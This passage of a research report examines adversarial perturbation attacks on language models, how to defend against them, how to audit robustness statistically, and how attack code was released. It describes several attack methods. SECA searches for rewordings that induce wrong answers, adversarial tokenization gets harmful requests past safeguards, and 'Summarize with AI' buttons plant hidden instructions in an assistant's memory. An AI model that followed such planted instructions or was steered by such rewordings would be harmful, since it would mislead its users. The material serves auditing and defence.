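In *LLM Lies*, Yao and colleagues proposed checking the model's uncertainty instead of the prompt. Their defence refuses to answer if the entropy of the first token is above a threshold:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of each possible first token. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads out. The four-word example from "So long and thanks for" has an entropy of 1.21 with natural logarithms. A threshold of 1.6 is about the entropy of a choice between five equally likely tokens.

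With that threshold, Vicuna still answered all of the original questions. It refused 61.5% of the questions with altered tokens and 46.1% of the random strings, but many attacks still got through. These percentages again match a sample of 26, with 16 and 12 refusals. With so few questions, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as about 11%. With a lower threshold, Vicuna would refuse more attacks but also more ordinary questions, since some have high entropy only because a good answer could begin in many ways.

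Fluent rewordings can probably get past this defence. When SECA's rewordings made GPT-4 answer wrongly, they usually did so on almost every try. The model must therefore have given the wrong letter a high probability in most of these cases, so the entropy of its first token was low.

### Comparing answers across rewordings

Another defence is to ask the same question in several ways and compare the answers. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, choosing the most common answer barely improved GPT-3.5's average accuracy.

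Disagreement is more useful as a warning. In that study it would have flagged almost a third of the TruthfulQA questions, and an operator could send such cases to a person or a stronger model. The check takes a lot of work, because it requires writing five wordings, generating an answer to each and comparing the results. It also misses any mistake the model repeats for every wording.

Of the defences that leave the model unchanged, rewording the input has the best chance against a fluent attack. SECA tries up to 270 rewordings to find a harmful one, and the models it attacked usually answered the original question correctly. A fresh rewording might therefore bring back the right answer, while asking again with the harmful wording would not help if the model consistently gets it wrong. This is a prediction based on how the attack works, and the defence could fail if the new wording keeps whatever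 misled the model.

Jain and colleagues split the same prompt into tokens in different ways instead of rewording it, so its meaning could not change. This method solved some programming problems that ordinary repeated sampling had missed. But resplitting makes prompts longer, and ordinary sampling solved more problems for the same number of prompt tokens.

### Restricting the possible answers

Constrained decoding limits which tokens a model can output. In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on multiple-choice questions with spacing errors, such as an extra space after "Answer:". Their method subtracts a penalty from the probability of every token outside an approved list. If a model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 and the approved option "B" 0.3, a penalty of 1 lowers "The" to −0.4, leaving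 "B" with the higher score.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the spacing errors cut Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 62.1% to 34.3%. The constraint raised it to 56.1% when the prompt also listed the permitted answers. Gemma 3 1B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to zero and recovered to just over 40%.

Guessing among five options should score about 20%, so a score of zero can't simply come from choosing the wrong ones. The test required an exact match, and the extra space probably made the model begin its answer with something other than an option letter. The constraint therefore seems to correct the answer's format more than the model's understanding of the question.

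Restricting a model's output to an approved list of answers can't stop SECA, because the wrong option is also on the list. It could make hallucination worse, since a model that can output only option letters has to guess when it would otherwise decline. It also helps little with open-ended questions, because nobody can list all the possible answers in advance.

### Training on perturbed text

Developers can also change the model itself, for example by splitting the training text into tokens at random, so that the model is trained on "young" both as one token and as "y" and "oung". *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) describes work by Cognetta and colleagues in which random splits improved a model's grasp of word parts and seemed to make it more robust to unusual tokens.

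The same approach may be useful for safety training. Geh and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) that splitting a harmful request into tokens in an unusual way can get it past a model's safeguards while the model still understands it. A model that recovers words well can therefore remain vulnerable if its safety training covered only the usual splits.

Speech recognition provides clearer evidence that training on noise can work. The large drop in hallucinations that *Calm-Whisper* reported came from retraining a small part of Whisper on recordings without speech, and the model lost almost no accuracy on speech. However, the improvement may not extend to other kinds of noise. In image classification, adversarial training made models worse on fog. Retraining also requires access to the model's parameters, which customers of a closed model don't have.

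Training a model on typing errors may not protect it from fluent rewordings. To train it on rewordings, developers would need many pairs of questions that are worded differently but mean the same thing, and the judge models that check such pairs make mistakes. If pairs such as 24 = 2p and 24 = 3p were mistakenly included, the model would learn to ignore a difference that changes the answer.

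## How do auditors tell the effect of a perturbation from chance?

A model can answer the same question differently each time, and an auditor has to allow for this when judging whether a typo did harm or a defence prevented it. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time, and a typo makes no difference. If the auditor asks a question once without the typo and once with it, there is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the first answer is right and the second wrong. Over 1,000 such questions, the typo would seem to break about 90 answers. It would also seem to repair about 90, and this balance is a clue that the typo had no effect.

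One answer per prompt can be enough to measure an average effect over many questions. If 130 answers went from right to wrong with the typo and 80 went from wrong to right, chance alone would produce such a lopsided result in fewer than 1 in 1,000 audits. But the auditor would need several answers to each version of a question to tell which of the 130 changes the typo had caused. Making the model always choose its most likely token doesn't fully solve the problem, because the tiny numerical differences that Hu and colleagues noticed can still change a result.

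### Comparing two sets of answers

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes distribution-based perturbation analysis, which requires only black-box access. The auditor samples *k* answers to the original prompt and *k* to the altered one. A separate embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and a program scores how similar each pair of lists is. "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" should score close to 1 because they mean the same thing.

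The program collects these scores into two sets. *P*₀ contains the similarity of every pair of original answers, which shows how much the model varies by itself. *P*₁ contains the similarity of every original answer to every altered one. With ten answers per prompt, there are 45 scores in *P*₀ and 100 in *P*₁. If the change has no effect, the two sets should look alike. Rauba and colleagues measure how far apart they are with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

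$$\omega = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s P_0(s)\log_2\frac{P_0(s)}{M(s)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s P_1(s)\log_2\frac{P_1(s)}{M(s)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_0 + P_1)$$

Here *P*₀(*s*) is the share of scores in the first set that equal *s*. With logarithms to base 2, ω is 0 when the sets have identical distributions and 1 when they have no scores in common.

Even without a real effect, ω is rarely zero, because two small samples always differ a little. The last step therefore mixes all 2*k* answers together, splits them at random into two new groups of *k*, and calculates ω again. After *B* such shuffles,

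$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with } \omega \text{ at least as large as the real one}}{1 + B}$$

If the perturbation had no effect, grouping the answers by prompt should separate them about as much as a random shuffle does. A small *p* means that few shuffles separate the answers at least as much as the real grouping does.

### A worked example with six answers

Suppose a model answers a patient's message with "see a doctor" all three times, but answers "rest at home" all three times when typos are added. Suppose also that two answers have a similarity of 1 if they give the same advice and 0.2 if they don't. The three scores in *P*₀ are then all 1, the nine in *P*₁ are all 0.2, and ω is 1, its maximum.

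There are only 20 ways to choose which three of the six answers go into the first group, so one can check them all.

| Answers in the first group | Number of splits | ω |
|---|---|---|
| Three "see a doctor" (the real split) | 1 | 1 |
| Two "see a doctor", one "rest at home" | 9 | 0.01 |
| One "see a doctor", two "rest at home" | 9 | 0.01 |
| Three "rest at home" | 1 | 1 |

Two of the 20 splits reach the real value, so *p* is 2/20, or 0.10. The advice has changed completely, yet the result isn't significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. If one of the altered answers had given a third kind of advice, only the real split would have reached 1, and *p* would have been 1/20, or 0.05. That is the smallest value possible with three answers per prompt, and it still isn't below the threshold. More shuffles would only repeat the same 20 splits, so auditors need more answers to get a smaller *p*.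 Four answers per prompt allow 70 splits and a *p* as low as 0.014, and five allow 252 splits and a *p* as low as 0.004.

The shuffle mixes answers rather than similarity scores because each answer contributes to several scores, so the scores are not independent pieces of evidence. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), an earlier version of the method by the same researchers, shuffled the scores. In the example, there are 220 ways to choose three of the 12 scores, so that approach would give a *p* of 1/220, or 0.0045, from the same six answers, which is far too low.

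### Results from the case studies

Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction to play a role. They expected the answers to stay the same for four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, and to change for a comedian, a robot from the future, a reviewer for an AI conference and a child. The table shows how many roles produced a significant shift.

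| Model | Medical roles | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Six other small models | 7 of 24 | 3 of 24 |

For GPT-4, ω was between 0.20 and 0.25 for the medical roles and 0.32 for the comedian. In this experiment, an ω of 0.2 is therefore not evidence of a real change, and an auditor who reported ω without the shuffles would mislead people.

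The paper concludes that smaller models are less robust, but Llama 3.1 8B did as well as GPT-3.5. Two of the other small models showed no significant shift for any role, which could mean that the roles had no effect or that the samples were too small to detect one. With 72 tests at a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce three or four of the 18 significant results.

A bigger problem is that the results depend on the embedding model. In one comparison, three of the eight roles had a significant effect with the embedding model the researchers mostly used, but all eight, including the medical ones, had a significant effect with each of three alternatives. Replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with other distance measures raised the number of significant roles from two to between three and eight. The ranking of the roles by effect size varied less, and the child always had the largest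 or joint largest effect. An auditor should therefore choose the embedding model and the distance measure before seeing any results.

Another case study altered patients' details in requests for advice on heart disease. Some changes, such as a different name, should not affect the advice, while others, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in a different risk group, should. Including both kinds catches a model that gives everyone the same reply, which would pass any test made up only of harmless changes. Phi-3 detected the most real changes when the researchers allowed a false alarm rate of 1%, and Mistral 7B detected the most when they allowed 5%.

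Prompt length also mattered. With prompts of 800 or 900 tokens, none of the eight roles had a significant effect. Detecting the effect of a short perturbation may therefore take many more samples in a long document than in a short question.

### A shift in meaning is not a failure

Distribution-based perturbation analysis does not check replies against a correct answer, so it would give a small *p* whether typos made the advice better or worse. It could also miss a rare but serious failure. If typos made 1 reply in 50 abusive and left the other 49 as they were, the similarity scores would barely change.

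To measure hallucination or toxicity, an auditor has to grade each answer and compare the number of failures. Suppose 1 of 30 answers to the original question is false, compared with 8 of 30 answers to the altered question. Fisher's exact test calculates how often randomly shuffling the 60 answers into two groups of 30 would split the nine failures at least this unevenly. Here, *p* is 0.026.

### How repeated tries inflate the failure rate

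If a model fails on a question with probability *p* each time, and the tries are independent, the chance that it gets all *K* tries right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *K* times. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With an error rate of 2% per try, the chance of 30 correct answers in a row is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. So if each question is tried 30 times, the model fails at least once on about 45% of questions.

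| Failure rate per try | At least one failure in 5 tries | At least one failure in 30 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 2% | 10% | 45% |
| 10% | 41% | 96% |

The formula applies to one question at a time. If a model always fails on 2% of the questions and never on the rest, its average failure rate is 2%, and trying each question 30 times still produces failures on only 2% of them. The best-of-*K* rate therefore depends on how the failures are spread over the questions as well as on how many there are.

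In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models and drew 49 replies per request under each of 49 sampling settings. About 20% of individual replies complied under nearly all the settings. But the share of requests with at least one compliant reply rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of a compliant reply to a small one.

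Auditors need to give unchanged prompts as many tries as perturbed ones, with the same settings. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The study counted a request toward the 89% if any of 392 replies succeeded, but the 31% came from a single reply per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

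They also sent 160 unaltered requests from another study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. The best of that study's 17 attacks had reached 88% with about 50 tries, although with a slightly different judge. Most of that attack's apparent success could have come from repeated tries.

An auditor can also require every try to succeed. On Kelly and colleagues' exam of easy questions, the top five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one will get a false impression of the models.

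### Choosing the worst of many rewordings

Suppose an auditor writes 20 harmless rewordings of a question, and the model fails on each 10% of the time, just as it does on the original. The auditor tests each rewording ten times and reports the worst result. There is a 77% chance that at least one rewording will fail three or more times out of ten, and so appear to at least triple the failure rate.

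With 20 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0025 here. Rauba and colleagues recommend it as a default. By their sample-size formula, keeping an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at this stricter threshold would take nearly twice as many answers per prompt.

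The other remedy is to run the chosen rewording again and count only the new answers. In the example, the failure rate of the worst rewording would fall to about 10%. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) similarly recommends running each attack many times, with no chat history, and recording the share of runs that succeed. Rerunning is the more practical remedy for a search as long as SECA's.

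Keeping only the questions that a model first answered correctly also inflates the attack success rate. If the model is right 80% of the time on every question, it will get about 20% of the kept questions wrong when asked them again in the same words. An attack success rate of 20% would then be no evidence that the perturbation had an effect. The auditor can estimate how much of the rate comes from chance by asking the original questions again and counting the wrong answers.

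### How a judge's mistakes change the result

The calculations so far assume that the auditor can recognise a failure. Let θ be the true failure rate, *s* the share of real failures that the judge model catches, and *f* the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{reported rate} = s\,\theta + f\,(1 - \theta)$$

Suppose 5% of the answers to the original questions are false, and the judge flags 90% of false answers and 10% of true ones. The reported rate is then 4.5% + 9.5% = 14%, and about two-thirds of the reported failures are false alarms. If typos raise the true rate to 10%, the reported rate rises to 18%. Both reported rates are too high, but the difference between them is four points, smaller than the true difference of five.

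Judging errors are a worse problem when they are more common on one version of the input than on the other. Suppose the typos don't make the replies any worse, only odd-looking, and the judge now flags 15% of the good ones. The reported rate rises from 14% to almost 19%, and the auditor finds an effect that doesn't exist. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that this could happen with gibberish attacks, which may draw confused replies that common judges mistake for successful attacks.

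A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still report different failure rates when the true rates are the same. In one example, both systems fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. For the first system, the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of good answers, so it reports a failure rate of 60%. For the second, it catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of good answers, so it reports 46%.

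If the auditor knows *s* and *f*, the correction is simple:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{s - f}$$

In the first example, (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) gives the true 5%. To estimate *s* and *f*, people have to grade a sample of the same answers, and that sample adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. When that judge passes 30% of the answers, getting a confidence interval less than ten points wide takes about 200 human-graded examples, however many answers the judge grades. Most effects of ordinary noise are smaller than ten points. The paper's method can narrow the interval by having people grade more of whichever kind of answer adds the most uncertainty, but an auditor looking for a two-point effect will still need either a better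 judge or a lot of human grading.

### Two audits by government institutes

An international network of government AI institutes has run joint tests that include changes to the input. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which two open models worked as agents, using software tools to solve security puzzles. The testers ran each of 79 puzzles ten times with a standard prompt, then with two other prompts that told the agent to reason step by step. One of these two also gave an example.

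| Prompt | Model E solved | Model F solved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 62.0% | 55.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning and an example | 62.8% | 50.8% |

All four changes are drops, and an auditor who ran each puzzle only once might have reported that the new prompts did harm. But a statistical model that allowed for differences between puzzles found no significant effect. Model E had mixed results on 49% of the puzzles, solving them on some tries but not others, and Model F had mixed results on 57%, so the results varied a great deal anyway. A real loss of a few points could go undetected amid so much variation, so the test doesn't prove the prompts were harmless.

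The same test contained an unplanned perturbation. One puzzle's prompt referred to the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", and this mistake caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

The other test used translation. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), two open models received the same harmful or risky requests in ten languages. Safeguards in the other languages stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results. Both people and a judge model graded the replies, and the human grade counted when the two disagreed, which avoids much of the trouble with judge models. However, the results come from a single run per language. Repeat runs in English and Japanese looked consistent, but small gaps between other languages could still be due to chance.

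In 2025, OpenAI tested its own models and Anthropic's against attempts to get past their safeguards. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, OpenAI's main score covered only the most harmful 10% of attempts. This is a worst-case measure, but it should rise less with the number of attempts than a score based on the single worst result.

### What an auditor should report

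Official guidance on this is limited. When NIST asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a project to improve ordinary tests, it said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". A guide from the institutes' network, NAAIMES (2026), leaves out adversarial testing and the interpretation of results. The table shows what a usable report might contain, using invented figures for a chatbot given input with typing errors.

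| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Neighbouring-key errors in 10% of words, in 500 published questions |
| Tries | 10 answers to each version of each question, with the same settings |
| Base rate | 3.0% of answers to the original questions were false |
| Effect size | 4.2% were false with typos, an increase of 1.2 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.0) |
| Severity | 6 of the 210 false answers to questions with typos could have caused injury; refusals counted separately |
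| Judge | People graded 200 answers to each version, and the report gives the judge's error rates for both |
| Model version | Exact version, date of the test, temperature and any system instructions |

Auditors should publish their questions where that is safe, because a failure rate means little if the questions don't test what the auditor says they do. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten prompts that an earlier study had classed as forbidden political requests. Only one clearly broke the developer's policy, and two clearly did not.

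Sampling more answers per question can't make up for having too few questions. If a model is always right on some questions and always wrong on others, 20 answers to each question give no more information than one. Auditors should therefore compute the interval for the effect size using the question, not the individual answer, as the unit.

The version matters because an update can make a failure rate out of date within months, as happened with Whisper in 2023.

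The most useful addition would be a record of every try on every question. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the data saved from earlier studies were not detailed enough to reanalyse. With a full record, readers could calculate the single-try rate, the best-of-30 rate or the share of questions on which the model never failed, instead of relying on the auditor's choice among them.

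## What have researchers released, and with what safeguards?

Researchers who search for inputs that make language models fail usually publish their code, and the safeguards they add are mostly warnings. Liang and colleagues, for instance, called access controls essential for attacks like SECA, but anyone can download their code. The table shows, in chronological order, how they and four other groups dealt with misuse.

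| Researchers | Misuse they warn about | What they released | Safeguards they describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Criminals using a model to deliver illegal messages | Attack code and examples of altered questions | A defence that declines to answer when the model is uncertain |
| Hardy and colleagues | Using the attacker to find faults in deployed systems or to produce unsafe text | Attack method and code | Content warnings, a screening model, and reuse of the attacks in safety training |
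| Rauba and colleagues | Evading detection and improving attacks | Audit code | None, because they consider misuse extremely unlikely |
| Liang and colleagues | Spreading misinformation and undermining trust in models | Attack code and the full instructions given to the helper models | Warnings and usage guidelines |
| Sharma and colleagues | Making systems that answer from documents less reliable | Attack code | None beyond a statement that their intent is diagnostic |

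These releases differ in how much work they leave to someone who wants to misuse them. A reader with only a description of a method must still write the program. Published code removes most of that work, and a list of successful prompts removes even the need to run the search.

### SECA's warning and its licence

Liang and colleagues warn at the start of their paper that people may use the method maliciously. In an appendix on its effects on society, they conclude that "careful access controls, responsible disclosure, and mitigation strategies are essential" to prevent this.

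*Semantically Equivalent and Coherent Attacks (SECA)* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) has a public code repository, and its README file repeats the warning. But as of June 2026, the README showed no access controls, such as an application form or a required user agreement. The code has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change or sell it as long as they keep the copyright and licence text.

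A disclaimer at the end of the README says that the code is for "research and educational purposes only" and makes users responsible for following the law and ethical standards, but the licence allows use for any purpose. Even if the disclaimer is binding, no one could enforce it without discovering the misuse and identifying the user.

The repository includes a runnable notebook that demonstrates an attack on Llama 3 8B. Users can choose among seven target models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and set the number of tries. Liang and colleagues describe the notebook as a minimal version for understanding the method. The README points to a file that identifies the test questions but doesn't list a file of harmful rewordings, so a user who wanted many rewordings would probably have to run the search.

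That search takes little computing time. Liang and colleagues report that attacking one model with 100 questions took 8 to 16 hours of processor time on graphics cards with about 24 gigabytes of memory. They had four of these cards, so running them all at once would have cut the time to two to four hours. Their appendices also contain the instructions for the models that write the rewordings, check their meaning and grade the answers. A competent programmer could therefore rebuild much of SECA from the paper alone, so restricting the repository now would achieve little.

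In some ways OpenAI has more control over SECA than its creators do, because the published method uses OpenAI's models to write and check the rewordings. Even attacking Llama requires access to them. OpenAI could cut off a customer it caught misusing the tool, but that person could switch to open models to write and check the rewordings. A company can also make its own model harder to attack by hiding the output probabilities that SECA's search needs.

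### How others extended the attack

Hiding the probabilities no longer prevents this kind of attack. In August 2026, ten months after SECA appeared, Sharma and colleagues published a version that needs only the text of a model's answers. They also adapted four older attacks from research on getting models to comply with harmful requests. They link to their code on the first page of the paper.

In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that someone could use these attacks to make a deployed system less reliable. They call their intent "strictly diagnostic" and argue that researchers need to see such weaknesses to build better systems. They may well be right, but their intent doesn't affect what other people do with the code, and the statement describes no limits on who can use it or how. They also name several possible defences, such as rewriting each question in a standard form before the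 model answers it, but leave a systematic study of them to future work.

Other groups had already published attack code that anyone could reuse. Liang and colleagues, for example, used a public program called nanoGCG to run the gibberish search they compared with SECA. An attacker who couldn't get SECA would therefore still have other tools.

### An earlier release with no warning

Yao and colleagues took fewer precautions when they released their code in 2023. They warned in the paper that the random-looking strings could be "disastrous" if a criminal used them, and they proposed a defence. But they included no ethics statement, and as well as explaining the method, they printed dozens of altered questions and random strings with the models' replies, including successful attacks.

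The *Hallucination Attack* README (Yao, Ning and colleagues, 2023) gives one command for running a demonstration and another for starting a new search. Users can also choose which model to attack. The README contains no warning about misuse, and it presents a fake news story made with the method as an example of what the code can do. It doesn't explain how to run the defence from the paper, so protecting a model would have taken a developer more work than attacking one.

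The code is of limited use to an attacker today because it can't run directly on a closed model. But the release would be hard to reverse, because deleting the original repository would not delete the copies other GitHub users have made. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the repository has an MIT licence and had 19 of these copies, called forks, when the index last updated its record in April 2025.

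### Safeguards for an attacker that writes toxic text

A method that searches for toxic text produces examples that can upset people even if nobody misuses them. Hardy and colleagues therefore consider two kinds of harm from their trained attacker, *ASTPrompter*. The first comes from the text it writes, which includes stereotypes, polarising political claims and sexual violence. The second comes from people using it to produce unsafe output instead of to test models.

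For the first kind, they suggest putting content warnings wherever the paper and code are available. The paper opens with such a warning, and its main example leaves out the name of the group the attacker blames for terrorism. These steps protect readers but don't make the method harder to misuse.

Hardy and colleagues also suggest telling users how to get Llama Guard so that they can screen the attacker's output. These instructions would also help someone reproduce the attack, since training the attacker requires the same classifier, but they probably add little risk because the classifier is already public.

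The proposal for the second kind of harm is more substantial because it turns the attacks into training data. Hardy and colleagues tested it on GPT-2. They paired lines that the attacker wrote with lines that an ordinary, untrained model wrote in the same conversations. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one text in each pair, to steer GPT-2 towards the ordinary lines.

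The table shows the average probability that the text was unsafe, according to Llama Guard. The combined score covers the attacker's line and GPT-2's reply together.

| Test | GPT-2's reply, before | GPT-2's reply, after | Combined, before | Combined, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from RealToxicityPrompts | 0.082 | 0.046 | 0.239 | 0.204 |
| Attacks by a TinyLlama attacker | 0.160 | 0.076 | 0.494 | 0.436 |

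The scores for GPT-2's own replies fell by 44% and 53%. The combined scores fell by only 12% to 15%, but they include the attacker's words, which training GPT-2 doesn't change, so the reply scores are the better measure of whether the training worked.

This result is encouraging but preliminary, as Hardy and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-2 had no earlier safety training, so it had plenty of room to improve. TinyLlama also produced by far the weakest attacker in the main experiments, so the result doesn't show that the training would protect a model against the strongest one. The training can protect only models whose developers use it, whereas anyone with the attack code can run it on an unprotected model.

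### Code for audits

Rauba and colleagues published code for a statistical test, not for an attack. They mention in their impact statement that someone could use the test's logic to evade detection or improve an attack, but they consider these risks "extremely unlikely in practice", without explaining why.

They are probably right about improving attacks. The test can't show whether answers became worse. At ten answers per prompt, it would also take 2,700 answers to check as many rewordings as SECA can try for one question. SECA gets a more useful signal from the probability of a single token.

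It is easier to imagine someone using the public test to evade detection. They could run it on their own altered prompts and keep only the ones it doesn't flag. Some of those prompts could still cause serious harm, because the test can miss rare failures. But auditors need to grade individual answers anyway, so this isn't a strong reason to withhold the code.

### The NeurIPS question on safeguards

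NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has authors answer a checklist about their paper. Question 11 on the 2025 version is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as pretrained language models, image generators and datasets collected from the internet.

This question fits attack code poorly, because a program that searches for harmful prompts is neither data nor a model. Authors who read it literally could answer "NA" (not applicable). But under the guidelines, "NA" means that the paper "poses no such risks", which would look odd beside a warning about malicious use. Two groups could therefore release similar code and, in good faith, give different answers. *ASTPrompter* would fit the question much better if its creators released the trained attacker, which is a model that writes harmful text.

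Liang and colleagues answered "Yes", citing the usage guidelines in their repository, their efforts to make the risk of misuse clear, and the appendix on societal effects. The NeurIPS guidelines suggest stronger measures, such as requiring users to follow usage rules, restricting access or adding safety filters. The SECA README comes closest to the first measure, but users can download the code without agreeing to anything.

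NeurIPS doesn't require these measures. In its guidelines, it acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult to provide and that many papers don't need them, and it asks authors only to make an honest effort. The "Yes" is defensible by that standard, but someone who read only that answer might expect more protection than the repository provides.

Question 10, on broader impacts, suits attack research better. It covers both good and bad effects on society, and the guidelines tell authors to point out any direct path to harmful uses. They also suggest "providing defenses in addition to attacks", which question 11 doesn't mention. Liang and colleagues answered "Yes" here too, and their appendix discusses both kinds of effect. However, they didn't test a defence, and the guidelines don't require authors to discuss one.

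Other checklist questions encourage reproducible work. Question 8 covers the computing resources needed to reproduce the experiments, and question 13 covers documentation of any new code or data. In response, Liang and colleagues listed their hardware and running times and pointed to the instructions in their appendices. That openness lets other researchers check the results, but it also makes misuse easier.

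Some papers have a free-form statement instead of answers to set questions. Rauba and colleagues, who published at ICML, another large machine learning conference, covered their method's benefits and risks in one paragraph. This format avoids having to decide whether code counts as data or a model. But it also let them dismiss the risk without giving a reason, whereas the NeurIPS checklist has a space for justifying each answer.

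### Notice to developers

Computer security researchers who find a flaw often practice "responsible disclosure", which usually means telling the company concerned before publishing, so that it has time to fix the problem. Liang and colleagues call responsible disclosure essential, but they don't say in their appendix whether they contacted OpenAI or the developers of the open models they attacked. Sharma and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and MiniMax, and they don't mention notifying any of these companies in their ethics statement.

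Hardy and colleagues and Rauba and colleagues don't mention contacting developers in their statements either. Any of these groups may have done so without reporting it, but readers can't tell from the statements whether a developer received a warning, how it responded, or whether it changed a model as a result. None of the NeurIPS questions on ethics, broader impacts and safeguards is directly about contacting developers, so authors can answer them without saying whether they did.

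Liang and colleagues reported the exact version of every model they tested, such as the release of GPT-4o mini dated July 18, 2024. OpenAI, or anyone else, could therefore run the same search on an old version and a newer one and compare the failure rates. A lower rate for the newer model would mean it was more robust to the attack, but not necessarily that OpenAI had acted on the paper, because models also improve for other reasons.

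Notifying developers helps less with open-weight models. If Meta learned of a weakness in Llama, it could train the next version differently, but it couldn't change the copies that people had already downloaded.

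## When should a perturbation method be released?

Researchers should usually release the code of a perturbation method, but be more careful with lists of prompts that work and with models trained to attack. Code alone rarely lets anyone hurt other people. Someone who alters their own question and gets a false answer has mostly misled themselves. Other people are harmed only if they use the altered prompt, rely on a model that has read it, or see the output and draw the wrong conclusion.

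### How an altered prompt could reach other people

People often run prompts that somebody else wrote, for example by copying a template or clicking a button on a website. Microsoft (2026) found companies exploiting this with "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one sent an assistant a prompt with a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The companies wanted the assistant to store the instruction in its memory and follow it in later conversations. Microsoft counted more than 50 of these prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and the tools for making them were freely available.

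Those companies used plain instructions, not perturbations, so the case is evidence about the route, not the method. A harmful rewording would be harder to spot, because a user who read it would see an ordinary question. If 10,000 people clicked a button whose wording drew a false answer 60% of the time, about 6,000 would get one. But SECA looks for a wording that produces one wrong answer to one question, so the attacker has to know in advance what the victims will ask. Liang and colleagues also found prompts on which the search made little progress. Most attackers would probably prefer a plain instruction to favour a company, because it also works on questions they haven't anticipated.

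Models also read text that their users rely on but didn't write, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI (2026) pays for reports of third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time, making it leak sensitive information or do something harmful.

The published searches for hallucinations are poorly suited to misleading a model through a document. Sharma and colleagues altered the question and left the document alone, but someone who sends a document usually controls only the document. The sender could also just write the falsehood into it. A perturbation would help the sender only if the document looked accurate to a person but made the model misreport it, and the main studies of rewording did not test that.

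Toxic output can reach people more directly. If a chatbot replied automatically in a public forum, someone could post a line like those *ASTPrompter* generates, and everyone reading the thread would see the abusive reply. So far, the evidence for this comes from simulated conversations with models that had no safety training.

### Staged outputs

Someone can also use a perturbation to make a product look worse than it is, by publishing the output without explaining how they got it. Google made a similar accusation in court after Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued it in Delaware over false statements by its AI tools, including accusations of sexual crimes. Google responded that Starbuck had deliberately misused the tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled, as Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation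 lawsuit*. A Google spokesperson had already said that "if you’re creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading", according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*.

Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams allowed the defamation claims over Google's Bard chatbot to proceed. In the opinion, Adams called the issues "a new frontier for defamation law". Adams only rejected Google's request to dismiss the case, so the ruling doesn't establish whether anyone staged the outputs.

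Plain questions can also produce damaging falsehoods, so a developer can't assume that an embarrassing output came from a perturbed prompt. In a letter published by her office, US Senator Blackburn complained to Google that its Gemma model had fabricated criminal allegations against her when asked whether she had faced any. Google's main model, Gemini, did not do so when asked the same question.

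Someone who wants to stage a bad output doesn't need a sophisticated search, because they can tell the model to lie and crop that instruction out of the screenshot. A fluent rewording would help them only if people demanded to see the whole conversation, since it would make the conversation look innocent. Public attack tools may still make it easier to dismiss honest complaints as staged. An auditor can guard against this by publishing the exact prompt, the results for the original wording and the number of tries.

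### Why outsiders need the methods

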